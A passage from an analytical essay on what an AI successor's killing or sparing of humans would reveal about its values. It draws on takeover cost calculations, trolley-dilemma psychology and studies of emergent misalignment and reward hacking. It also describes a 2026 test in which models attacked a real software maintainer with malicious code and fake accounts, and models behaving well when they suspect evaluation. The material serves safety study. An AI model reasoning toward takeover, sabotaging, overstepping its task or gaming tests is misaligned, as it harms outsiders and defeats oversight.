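He seems right about murder, since wanting to stay alive is among the easiest human preferences to recognize. His reply works less well against another of Soares's worries, that an AI might change people step by step, with their agreement each time, into something they would have refused to become at the start. By the end of the exchange, Soares gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. This would show that the AI had an interest in humans but not much kindness toward them.

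### A small preference and a small share

An AI with a real preference for human survival might still not give up resources for it. A reader of Redwood's notes pointed out that even if sparing Earth meant losing only one galaxy in a billion, the AI would still lose a whole galaxy it could use for other things. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to human survival.

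Greenblatt answered that he meant caring enough to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they are. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter might not care in this way. But many people do, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

The same reader asked why only the good small motives should count, since an AI might also have a slight wish to make Earth beautiful, restore its ecosystems or cure cancer, and satisfy it in a way that killed everyone. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive would take few resources, even while doing something that destroyed Earth.

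How long an AI would wait to spare humans depends heavily on how it cares about them. In an example from the reader who gave at most 10–15%, an AI loses one unit of value for every person it kills and can get 1,000 units from a star. For this AI, killing 8 billion people is as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader suggested that it would slow its industry to spare them. But on Ord's figures, each year of delay loses at least 200 billion stars, so the AI would wait at most about twenty minutes to save everyone.

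### What a killing rules out

Let *c* be the share of its eventual resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and let *k* be its kindness, the share it would be willing to give up for them. Suppose the AI is secure, expects nothing in return and follows no rule against killing. It then kills people for the resources if *k* is less than *c* and spares them if *k* is greater. Killing them therefore shows that *k* is below *c*, while sparing them shows only that *k* is above *c*.

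What an AI's choice to spare or kill people reveals about its kindness depends on how much of its resources sparing them would take. Suppose the largest share it would give up for people is equally likely to fall in each tenfold band between a trillionth and the whole. There are twelve bands, so there is a 25% chance that it would give up at least a thousandth. If sparing people takes a billionth, doing so raises that chance only to 33%, while killing them shows that the AI's kindness is in the lowest quarter of the range. If sparing people takes a thousandth, doing so proves that the AI would give up at least that much, but killing them lowers the chance that it would give up at least a billionth only from 75% to 67%.

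An AI would give up much more by sparing humans during a struggle for power than after winning it. If killing most people would raise its chance of winning from 90% to 95%, sparing them would lose it about a twentieth of what it could expect to gain. An AI willing to give humans only a thousandth of the universe would still kill them. This is why Greenblatt thinks tiny motives to spare humans would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. It is also why an AI's killing out of fear is weaker evidence about its kindness than killing after victory. An AI with a firm rule against killing would spare people in both cases, because it wouldn't weigh their lives against what it could gain.

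The threshold is weaker evidence of an AI's ultimate aims. If sparing people takes a billionth of its resources, a merciful AI could still use the other 99.9999999% to make paper clips. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider the universe wasted even if a happy human population survived in a terrarium. If a secure AI killed people to save that billionth, we could at least rule out any aims that would set aside that much for them, which almost certainly include any aims that are good by considered human standards. The inference is weaker if good is measured by total welfare. A month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, which could hold an enormous number of happy lives, so a well-meaning AI might regard the delay as a moral loss and kill people to avoid it.

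### A thousand years of waiting

A successor that waited for a peaceful decline would have to wait a long time. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be half the size of the one before. Going from 8 billion people to one would take about 33 halvings, or roughly 1,000 years at thirty years per generation. If women had 1.9 children each, it would take more than 13,000 years.

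Suppose first that the successor did nothing else while it waited. By Ord's yearly figure, it would lose about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe over a thousand years. That is some 3,000 galaxies, or 12,000 times what it would lose in a month. Waiting for the slower decline would take longer, but the successor would still lose only about one part in 400,000.

While it waited, the successor could build its industry in space and send ships to other galaxies as people went on living on Earth. It would give up the use of Earth and a little sunlight, and starting its industry elsewhere would delay it by less than three years, by Greenblatt's estimate. That loss is still less than a billionth of the total, so a successor with almost no kindness could let humans dwindle over a thousand years.

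An AI may spare humans and wait without caring about them. Ord points out that a year's delay is worth it if it improves a civilisation's chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. The same calculation applies to an AI whose plans are worthless. Suppose a war with humans carried a 0.1% chance of losing everything, and waiting carried no risk. Even if the AI had to put off all its plans for a thousand years, its expected loss from war would be 5,000 times its loss from waiting. A patient AI that wanted only paper clips would therefore wait. It would fight only if waiting were also dangerous, for instance because humans might build a rival.

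These sums would be very different for an impatient AI. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of what it wanted by waiting a month, nearly a million times as much as a billionth. If it killed people to avoid that delay, its kindness might still be several times greater than a ten-thousandth. Greenblatt adds that an AI this impatient would have less reason to take over in the first place and more reason to accept a deal with humans. If it did take over but accepted a year's delay to leave Earth to the people living there, it would give up 1% of what it wanted. Unless somebody was compensating it, that would be much better evidence of kindness than a patient AI waiting a thousand years.

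## Evidence from people: willingness to harm, motives and later rule

Premise 5 in the argument from the alien fleet is that successors with neither kindness nor a rule against killing are more likely to have bad ultimate aims. Nobody can test this on AIs that have replaced a species. But psychologists have studied whether people who are more willing to kill also care less about others, and political scientists have compared the governments that follow armed and peaceful uprisings.

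### Who would push the stranger

Most of the psychological evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which people must decide whether to kill one person to save several. In the most famous one, a runaway train car is heading for five workmen, and a bystander on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing a large stranger onto the track. As many as 90% of people refuse to push him. Psychologists usually call pushing the "utilitarian" choice, whatever the pusher's reasons, because it saves more lives.

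Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 14 such dilemmas to 208 undergraduates. The students also filled in questionnaires on psychopathic traits (low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking), Machiavellianism (cynicism and manipulation) and the feeling that life is meaningless. Students who were more inclined to sacrifice someone tended to score higher on all three. The correlations were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.21, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

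A correlation of 0.38 is respectable for personality research, but there are still many exceptions. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a student with above-average willingness to sacrifice someone has about a 62% chance of also being above average in psychopathic traits, compared with 50% for a student picked at random.

Later research suggests an even weaker link. Marshall, Watts and colleagues tested 191 undergraduates with two kinds of dilemma and five measures of psychopathic traits in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (2017). Only one of the ten correlations supported the link, and it was 0.15. The dilemma scores were not very reliable, which could have hidden a weak link. But the researchers' earlier analysis of 23 studies also found an average correlation of only 0.16, which would lower the 62% to 55%. Bartels and Pizarro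 mention several studies of psychiatric patients and criminal offenders that found no reliable link. They suggest that these people may give the answers they think a normal person would.

### Counting lives or not minding deaths

Someone might push the stranger because they think five deaths are worse than one, or because killing doesn't bother them much. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues tried to find out which, using four online samples of 190 to 283 Americans each. They reasoned that people who pushed out of concern for everyone's welfare should also be more willing to help distant strangers.

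They weren't. In the first sample, people who chose the sacrifice were somewhat more tolerant of dishonesty at work, such as an executive padding an expense account (a correlation of 0.25). In the second, they offered slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to a charity for poor countries (−0.12), although this difference was no longer clear once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. In the third, their choices were unrelated to whether they thought rich people should help poor foreigners or make sacrifices for future generations. Psychopathic traits did not predict approval of the sacrifice in that sample, but they did in three others.

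People in the fourth sample could give away up to $1 of a real bonus. They gave 36 cents on average, and 41% gave nothing. Neither their answers to the dilemmas nor their psychopathic traits predicted how much they gave. The sums may have been too small to reveal much, but this was the only measure of what people did rather than what they said.

A successor that killed people for their resources would be killing for its own purposes, not to save lives. Some dilemmas in the second sample come closer to this because the killer also benefits. In one, smothering a crying baby is the only way for a parent to keep themselves and other civilians hidden from enemy soldiers. Psychopathic traits correlated more strongly with saying one would carry out such killings (0.41) than with saying one would kill when only other people benefited (0.28). Killing for gain therefore seems to be better evidence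 of callousness than killing to save others.

What people say they would do may also reveal more about them than their moral opinions do. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits predicted whether people said they would sacrifice someone, but not whether they thought doing so was acceptable. The first result only just reached statistical significance, but it fits the second sample of Kahane and colleagues, in which psychopathic traits correlated at 0.37 with people's forecasts of their own behaviour and at 0.22 with their approval of the sacrifice.

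Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, defended people who would push one person to their death to save several. An ordinary dilemma can't distinguish someone who wants to save the most lives from someone who doesn't mind killing, since both give the same answer. Conway and colleagues used a method that separates the two by including dilemmas in which the harm does little good, such as killing someone to spare others mild discomfort, which a person trying to save the most lives would refuse to do.

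The usual analysis reproduced many of the 2015 findings. The new method showed that people with antisocial traits were less reluctant to cause harm but no keener to save lives. It also showed that ordinary people's willingness to sacrifice someone partly reflected a moral concern to minimise harm. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with a later version of the method, describes the link between psychopathic traits and weaker respect for moral norms as very robust. Several studies also found that people with these traits paid less attention to consequences, but others didn't replicate this.

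The newest evidence falls between the two camps. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, asked people to judge arguments between fictional participants, then sorted 787 of those people into four groups by their verdicts. About 54% consistently opposed sacrificing one person to save more, and 22% consistently accepted it. Another 10% accepted a death only as a side effect, not as a means. The remaining 14% took no strong side on sacrifice but thought people had a duty to make large donations to distant strangers. This last group was the most likely to choose to sacrifice themselves in a runaway trolley dilemma that offered that option.

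Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that people who accept sacrificing some lives to save more want to minimise harm, but that their concern is "restricted", because they don't feel bound to give up much of their own for strangers. Among these people, those with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to consequences, which is hard to explain if callousness makes people count lives.

So the purpose of a killing matters. Many decent people would make the same choice as an AI that killed one person to save five, but an AI that killed everyone to avoid a month's delay would look more like a person who kills to prevent mild discomfort, unless it put an enormous value on what it could do with that month.

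### Accepting harm and caring about everyone

Even if a person clearly rejects the rule against killing, we can't infer much about what they want. Kahane points out in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that utilitarians and egoists both reject many conventional moral rules, though their aims are very different.

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) therefore built a questionnaire that measures the two things separately. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four measure acceptance of instrumental harm. One of these is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five measure impartial beneficence, or concern for everyone's welfare even at great personal sacrifice. One of these is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney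 to someone who needs it.

The two halves, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04 in a sample of 960 Americans and 0.14 in another of 282. In the smaller sample, people who accepted instrumental harm tended to have more psychopathic traits (0.30) and slightly less empathy (−0.16). People with high impartial beneficence tended to have more empathy (0.33) and to offer more of an imaginary bonus to charity (0.40). Accepting harm was almost uncorrelated with the size of the offer (0.03).

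Kahane and colleagues also sorted the 282 people by whether they scored high or low on beneficence and on instrumental harm. Fifty scored high on both, 118 low on both, 67 high only on beneficence, and 47 high only on harm. If low beneficence stands for bad aims, then 28% of the people with bad aims accepted harm, compared with 43% of those with good aims, a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Learning that someone accepts instrumental harm would therefore lower the probability that their aims are bad, from 59% to 48%.

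That result shouldn't carry much weight. Agreeing with any of the nine statements raises a person's score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both halves. By contrast, on another measure, people who accepted instrumental harm were less likely to agree that protecting the environment matters because of its effects on future humans (−0.21). This is the closest any of these studies comes to asking what people want for the long-run future, but it is a single question. The safest reading is that ordinary people's acceptance of harm reveals little about their aims.

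The results were very different when the researchers gave the scale to 81 academics and graduate students who worked on ethics. The correlation between the halves was 0.75. Under the same assumptions as before, a philosopher with above-average acceptance of harm would have about a 77% chance of being above average in impartial beneficence. The correlation is probably high partly because the researchers deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it. But the two attitudes are also logically connected, because someone who believes that only total welfare matters must conclude both that they should make great sacrifices for strangers and that they may kill when it does more good. For such people, accepting harm is evidence of generous aims, at least on a welfare standard.

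An AI that reasoned from an explicit theory of value might resemble the philosophers more than the general public. The hedonium builder is an extreme example of such an AI. But the philosophers were only giving opinions, and a person who approves of torture in an imaginary emergency may be quite unlike one who would carry it out.

People seem to treat a refusal to sacrifice others as a sign of character. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports five studies in which people preferred partners who rejected such sacrifices, thought them more moral and trusted them more in economic games. This preference makes sense if the worry is that a partner might one day sacrifice you. But the studies don't show that the trusted partners had better aims, and a refusal to sacrifice others wouldn't help anyone distinguish Carlsmith's law-abiding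 paperclip lovers from people who would put a galaxy to better use.

### Governments after violent and peaceful campaigns

Personality questionnaires can't show what people would do with real power. Movements that bring down governments sometimes get that power, and the difference in how violent and peaceful movements use it looks much larger than any effect in the psychological research.

In their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They estimated that a country had a 57% chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, and a less than 6% chance after a successful violent one.

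*The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (Bayer, Bethke and Lambach, 2016) found that democracies whose transitions involved nonviolent resistance survived substantially longer than others. *Nonviolent Resistance and the Quality of Democracy* (Bethke and Pinckney, 2019) found that these democracies were also better ones, mainly because people were freer to express themselves and form associations.

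These results would look much the same if violent and peaceful movements wanted exactly the same thing but faced different opponents, so on their own they can't show that movements willing to kill mostly don't want democracy. Suppose there are 100 successful campaigns against harsh governments and 100 against mild ones. In the first group 80% are violent, compared with 20% in the second, because people who can't protest safely are more likely to take up arms. Suppose also that a campaign leads to democracy 10% of the time in the harsh countries and 60% of the time in the mild ones, whatever its motives or methods. Then 50 of the 100 nonviolent campaigns lead to democracy, but only 20 of the 100 violent ones.

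The African National Congress shows that repression can change a movement's methods without changing its aims. It relied on petitions, strikes and protests for almost half a century, and took up arms in 1961, the year after South Africa's government banned it. It had wanted votes for everyone before it took up arms, and it still did when it won the 1994 election.

Fighting can also change a movement. Insurgents need secrecy and obedience, and their commanders finish the war with an army they can turn on their rivals. The organisers of a peaceful movement have to persuade people who are free to leave, which is good practice for running a democracy. Bethke and Pinckney's finding about expression and association fits this explanation well. If the explanation is right, violence makes later rule worse, but it isn't evidence that the movement started with bad aims. For an AI, whether a struggle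 would change its values is a separate question from what its values were beforehand.

Bayer, Bethke and Lambach later compared Benin with Namibia in a study that civilresistance.info's *Daniel Lambach* page summarises. In Benin, strikes and protests forced the dictator to accept free elections, and he lost the presidency in 1991. In Namibia, the liberation movement SWAPO fought South African rule for more than twenty years before independence in 1990. Power has changed hands between rivals several times in Benin, while SWAPO has won every national election in Namibia. That fits the general pattern, but SWAPO, unlike Benin's protesters, was fighting a foreign army. Namibia has also remained a democracy, while Benin kept all opposition parties out of its 2019 parliamentary election.

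To isolate prior motives, researchers would need movements that faced the same opponent, with the same chance of winning peacefully, but made different choices about whether to use violence. Such cases are rare, and researchers would also have to measure what the leaders wanted before the fighting started.

These comparisons also concern violence during a struggle, when killing reveals least about values. A movement's conduct after it has won should be a better guide. José Figueres won a civil war in Costa Rica in 1948. He abolished the army within months and handed the presidency to the winner of the disputed election the following year. The Khmer Rouge won a civil war in Cambodia in 1975. They immediately forced everyone out of the capital and began killing officials of the defeated government, and more than a million people died under their rule over the next four years. Both had used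 force to win, but their conduct in the first few months was a good sign of what would follow. These two cases were chosen for their contrast, so they can't show how reliable that sign is.

### From people to AIs

The best human evidence for premise 5 comes from questionnaires on psychopathic traits rather than from the dilemmas. Premise 5 concerns agents that lack kindness, and these questionnaires measure something close to that directly. In the second sample of the 2015 study, people with more psychopathic traits identified much less with humanity as a whole (−0.40) and were much more likely to say that only self-interested actions are rational (0.58). *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a meta-analysis, reports that psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism are substantially correlated with one another. These links are several times stronger than the average link between psychopathic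 traits and willingness to sacrifice someone.

Some of this is an effect of the questionnaires. One item on the psychopathy scale is the statement that success depends on the survival of the fittest and that the respondent is not concerned about the losers. Agreeing with that is close to endorsing egoism, so it is unsurprising that the same people agree with egoism later in the survey. In the one test with real money, psychopathic traits made no difference.

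But the link is probably not only an artefact. The same sympathy that makes it hard to hurt the person in front of you can also make you care about strangers, so people born with little sympathy will tend to lack both that reluctance and that concern. Davidson's suspicion that humans who seize power are often self-obsessed as well as ruthless relies on such traits occurring together.

In humans, evolution produced both restraint and concern for others partly through the same emotions. But developers could train an AI to refuse to harm anyone without making it care about people's welfare, just as they can train it to refuse to discuss explosives without giving it an opinion on their use in mining.

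People with bad aims usually want good things for too few people, but an AI's worst aims might be of a kind no human has had. Presumably no participant in these studies wanted to turn a galaxy into paper clips, so the correlations they found can't show whether callous agents are more likely to want that.

The main reason to expect some of the human pattern in AIs is that today's models learn from human writing. In fiction, history and gossip, people who kill for convenience are usually selfish in other ways too. A model that learns to predict such text has to learn which traits go together, so training that pushes it towards one of them might bring out the others. This is easier to test than claims about a future successor, and researchers have already given the Oxford scale to language models.

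## Evidence from AI models: does bad conduct go with bad values?

Training a language model to do one narrow kind of harm can make it hostile in general. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the most direct evidence that bad traits go together in AIs, as they sometimes do in people.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of misaligned answers at 20%, rising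 to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in programming.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly hostile. The researchers' explanation was that slipping flaws into the work of someone who trusts you implies malice, while giving a teacher the flawed examples they asked for doesn't.

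This partly supports premise 5, which links unkindness to bad ultimate aims. Training a model towards one kind of malice also produces other kinds, so the traits must be linked somehow inside the model. But the researchers trained the models to behave badly, and didn't measure how often models that do harm without such training also have bad aims.

The hostile models also resemble villains from human history and fiction. One test question offers the model a single wish, regardless of the consequences, which comes close to asking about its ultimate aims. But answering a question in a chat is very different from planning what to do with a galaxy. Admiring Nazis is also a distinctly human kind of bad value, unlike wanting to make paper clips.

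### Cheating with and without permission

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can catch its errors. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models that learned to do this also began cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging safety research and pretending to share the developers' goals. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction in that misconduct at 75–90%.

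Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They then tested it for other bad conduct, such as using blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored worse than models that had never cheated, while those that had cheated with permission scored about the same. A replication by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it used, and nobody has explained the difference.

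What these models' cheating revealed about their values seems to have depended on how they understood it. Similarly, a punch thrown in a mugging is a bad sign about how someone treats other people, but the same punch thrown in a boxing match is not.

The same would be true of a successor. Suppose an AI destroyed everyone's bodies and kept their minds only as software. This would be fairly weak evidence of callousness if the AI believed it was rescuing people and had some reason to think they would agree, but much stronger evidence if it knew they would object.

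An AI's own account of how it understands an act may be misleading. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model a lasting belief that cheating was fine by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model passed ordinary tests for this belief. It spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of its own attempts. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its training runs ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

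Jose and Stastny suspect that models learn to associate cheating with general badness from the enormous amount of text in their original training, and that the invented documents were too few to break the link. Whatever the mechanism, the view the model expressed didn't determine how the cheating affected it. Similarly, if an AI killed people and gave a calm, consistent account of why this was right, that account might not determine how the killing affected it.

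### Gentle in one setting and hostile in another

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, were poisonous and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

They found the same pattern with insecure code. When they mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even if 90% of the mixture was insecure code. The figure rose to 25% when they told the model to format its answers like code.

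One of the original comparisons was also less clear-cut than it had looked. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, seemed harmless after learning to write insecure code for teachers. But when questions mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, as its training examples had, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. So a harmless explanation for an act can hide some of the resulting misalignment as well as prevent it.

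In Anthropic's study, further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chats. But when the models worked as agents, carrying out longer tasks with tools, up to 70% of it remained on some tests.

These results are a reason for caution about a successor that treats humans well. Developers put a great deal of effort into how AIs treat the people they talk to. A successor might therefore be reliably gentle with humans but behave quite differently towards digital workers or young alien civilisations, because nothing in those situations would resemble the conversations in which it learned to be gentle. If a successor killed humans, that would be stronger evidence about its values. It would have behaved terribly in the setting where its training in good conduct had been most thorough, so observers would have little reason to hope for better elsewhere.

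### The attack in July 2026

All of these models had extra training that made them worse. A more worrying case involved a model that nobody had tried to corrupt.

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

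The attack would reveal much less about Mythos 5's values if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise than if it knew the maintainer was a real person. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI as unsure, at first, when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models had a better excuse. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the real internet.

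Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI later tested the excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the episode in a simulator that couldn't reach the internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

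When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked much less often, in only 3 of 25 runs. The model seems to have had a conduct norm of obeying explicit limits, though an imperfect one, while the stranger's interests had almost no influence on what it did. This is close to the difference between following a rule and being kind. A successor would have nobody left to give it orders, so a norm of obedience would not protect anyone from it.

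Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in only three models.

### Convenient mistakes

Models now write out their reasoning before they act, and AISI's researchers could read it. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model.

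When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer, it often said that he or she was simulated, and gave bad reasons. It took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a trap, although many human programmers keep such files. In about one answer in six, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be an outsider. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any of the models, was for the conclusion that the target was simulated.

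They call this motivated reasoning. They guess that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, and so favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them carry on. They admit the evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model. They also rely heavily on written reasoning, which may not show what drives a model's behaviour.

A successor that suspected it was being tested might hold back, but the July incident raises the opposite possibility, that an AI might treat its suspicion that people aren't real as permission to hurt them. Being mistaken about this would only partly excuse it. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush may honestly believe there is a deer in it, but someone who cared about people walking nearby would have checked. Similarly, an AI that killed billions of people because of a few convenient arguments would have shown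 that it cared little about whether it was wrong.

The model's actions seem a better guide than its answers to what an AI would do with power, because the model took them while pursuing a goal. Its answers show that it can recognise harm, so its bad conduct didn't come from ignorance, and making AIs better at ethics wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### Good behaviour from models that suspect a test

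AISI also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 never did it either, but its reasoning suggests that practical obstacles were the main reason, so its restraint is weak evidence of good values. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack harmful or outside the task.

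Even Opus 5.5's record is hard to interpret, because the newer Anthropic models considered whether they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at noticing when they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

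Clean runs are much weaker evidence of good values when models often recognise tests and behave well because of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all models are bad, and that bad models would attack in 60% of runs and good ones in 2%. If no model ever recognises a test, one clean run lowers the probability that a model is bad from 50% to 29%, and ten clean runs lower it to about 0.01%. Now suppose that both kinds of model recognise the test 90% of the time and always behave well when they do. One clean run then lowers the probability only to about 49%, and ten to about 35%.

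Researchers can't rule out that a model suspected a test by looking only at runs in which its reasoning didn't mention one, because it may not write its suspicion down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the scenarios were for, it identified them as tests of alignment 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea while working.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Its attacks are therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat real people, though they still went beyond the limits of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad conduct as important evidence even when a model states that nothing is real. Models sometimes reach that conclusion in ordinary use, and OpenAI found it in 0.76% of the internal work it examined.

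This advice seems right, and it means that good and bad conduct in a test should be treated differently. Almost any model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it, but no obvious reason to make itself look worse than it is by misbehaving.

### Moral questionnaires for language models

Researchers have also been giving AIs the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale since at least 2022, when *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* described testing the moral-judgement model Delphi with it. The scale's two halves measure impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm, which are almost unrelated in ordinary people.

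*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapted the scale for language models and added many new statements. Most of the models gave answers that favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, so in today's models the two good answers do usually go together.

But this isn't evidence that one leads to the other. Developers train nearly all of these models to be helpful and harmless assistants, which would produce both answers even if the underlying traits were unrelated. Premise 5 also depends on whether a model that accepted harm would care less about strangers, and if almost every model rejects harm, there are too few exceptions to tell.

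The statements also suit people better than machines. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reproduces one statement that a person must sacrifice a leg if this is the only way to save someone's life. Agreeing takes some courage for a human but none for a model, which can't make that sacrifice. A more relevant statement endorses political oppression for a limited period if that is the only way to ensure people's overall well-being. A well-meaning AI planning a takeover would presumably agree with it, although after the July incident nobody should rely on its answer.

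*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models were more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others when they discussed dilemmas in groups than when they answered alone. A successor might well be a society of AIs, so its members' individual opinions could be a poor guide to what it would do.

A better test would compare models that differ in how they actually treat people, by giving each one control of something valuable in a setting it believed was real and observing what it did. This would be difficult because the models are quick to suspect a test, and it would be dangerous if the setting were real.

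### From trained models to a successor

If the link between different kinds of bad conduct comes from human writing, other writing could produce other links. Jose and Stastny showed this on a small scale. Teaching Llama to cheat hardly affected its answers to ethical questions. They then trained it on about 19,000 invented documents in which AIs that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After that, teaching it to cheat led it to give more answers based on consequences. An AI that learned mostly from text by other AIs, or from trial and error, might have combinations of traits that no human has had.

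The human pattern might still be hard to remove. In the same experiments, further training added a new link fairly easily but failed to break an old one. That training used hundreds of millions of words or word fragments, compared with trillions in a model's original training. A successor that took power soon after people had trained it would probably still have much of the human pattern. If it killed people, that would be a reason to expect it to have other recognisably human bad values.

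A successor that had been rebuilding itself for a century is much harder to judge. It could have separated traits that training had joined, for example by keeping its curiosity and removing any sympathy that got in the way. It might also have resolved the sort of conflict that Mythos 5 showed between its answers and its actions, either by starting to act on its judgement that hurting strangers is wrong or by revising that judgement to fit what it was already doing. The motivated reasoning in the July incident suggests that the second is a real possibility.

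Self-modification would also make an AI's conduct more informative in one respect. Clumsy training often explains misconduct by today's models. But an AI that could change its own motives, and had considered them for a long time, could have made itself kinder. If it then killed people it could easily have spared, it would have chosen to remain indifferent to them.

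## When a peaceful decline is not free of coercion

When human numbers or influence fall slowly over several generations, it may be unclear whether anyone caused the fall, whereas it is usually clear who is responsible for a massacre. People might have fewer children because they prefer other things, because they can't afford a family, or because AIs have quietly arranged their lives to have that effect. A census could record the same decline in each case, but not every cause would reveal something about the AIs' values.

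### Power given up and power taken

Matthew Barnett thinks it matters a great deal how AIs come to power. In a 2025 discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where the AI safety researcher posts brief comments, Barnett distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful or voluntary disempowerment, in which humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. He considers the first morally bad and thinks the second will probably be good, or at least neutral.

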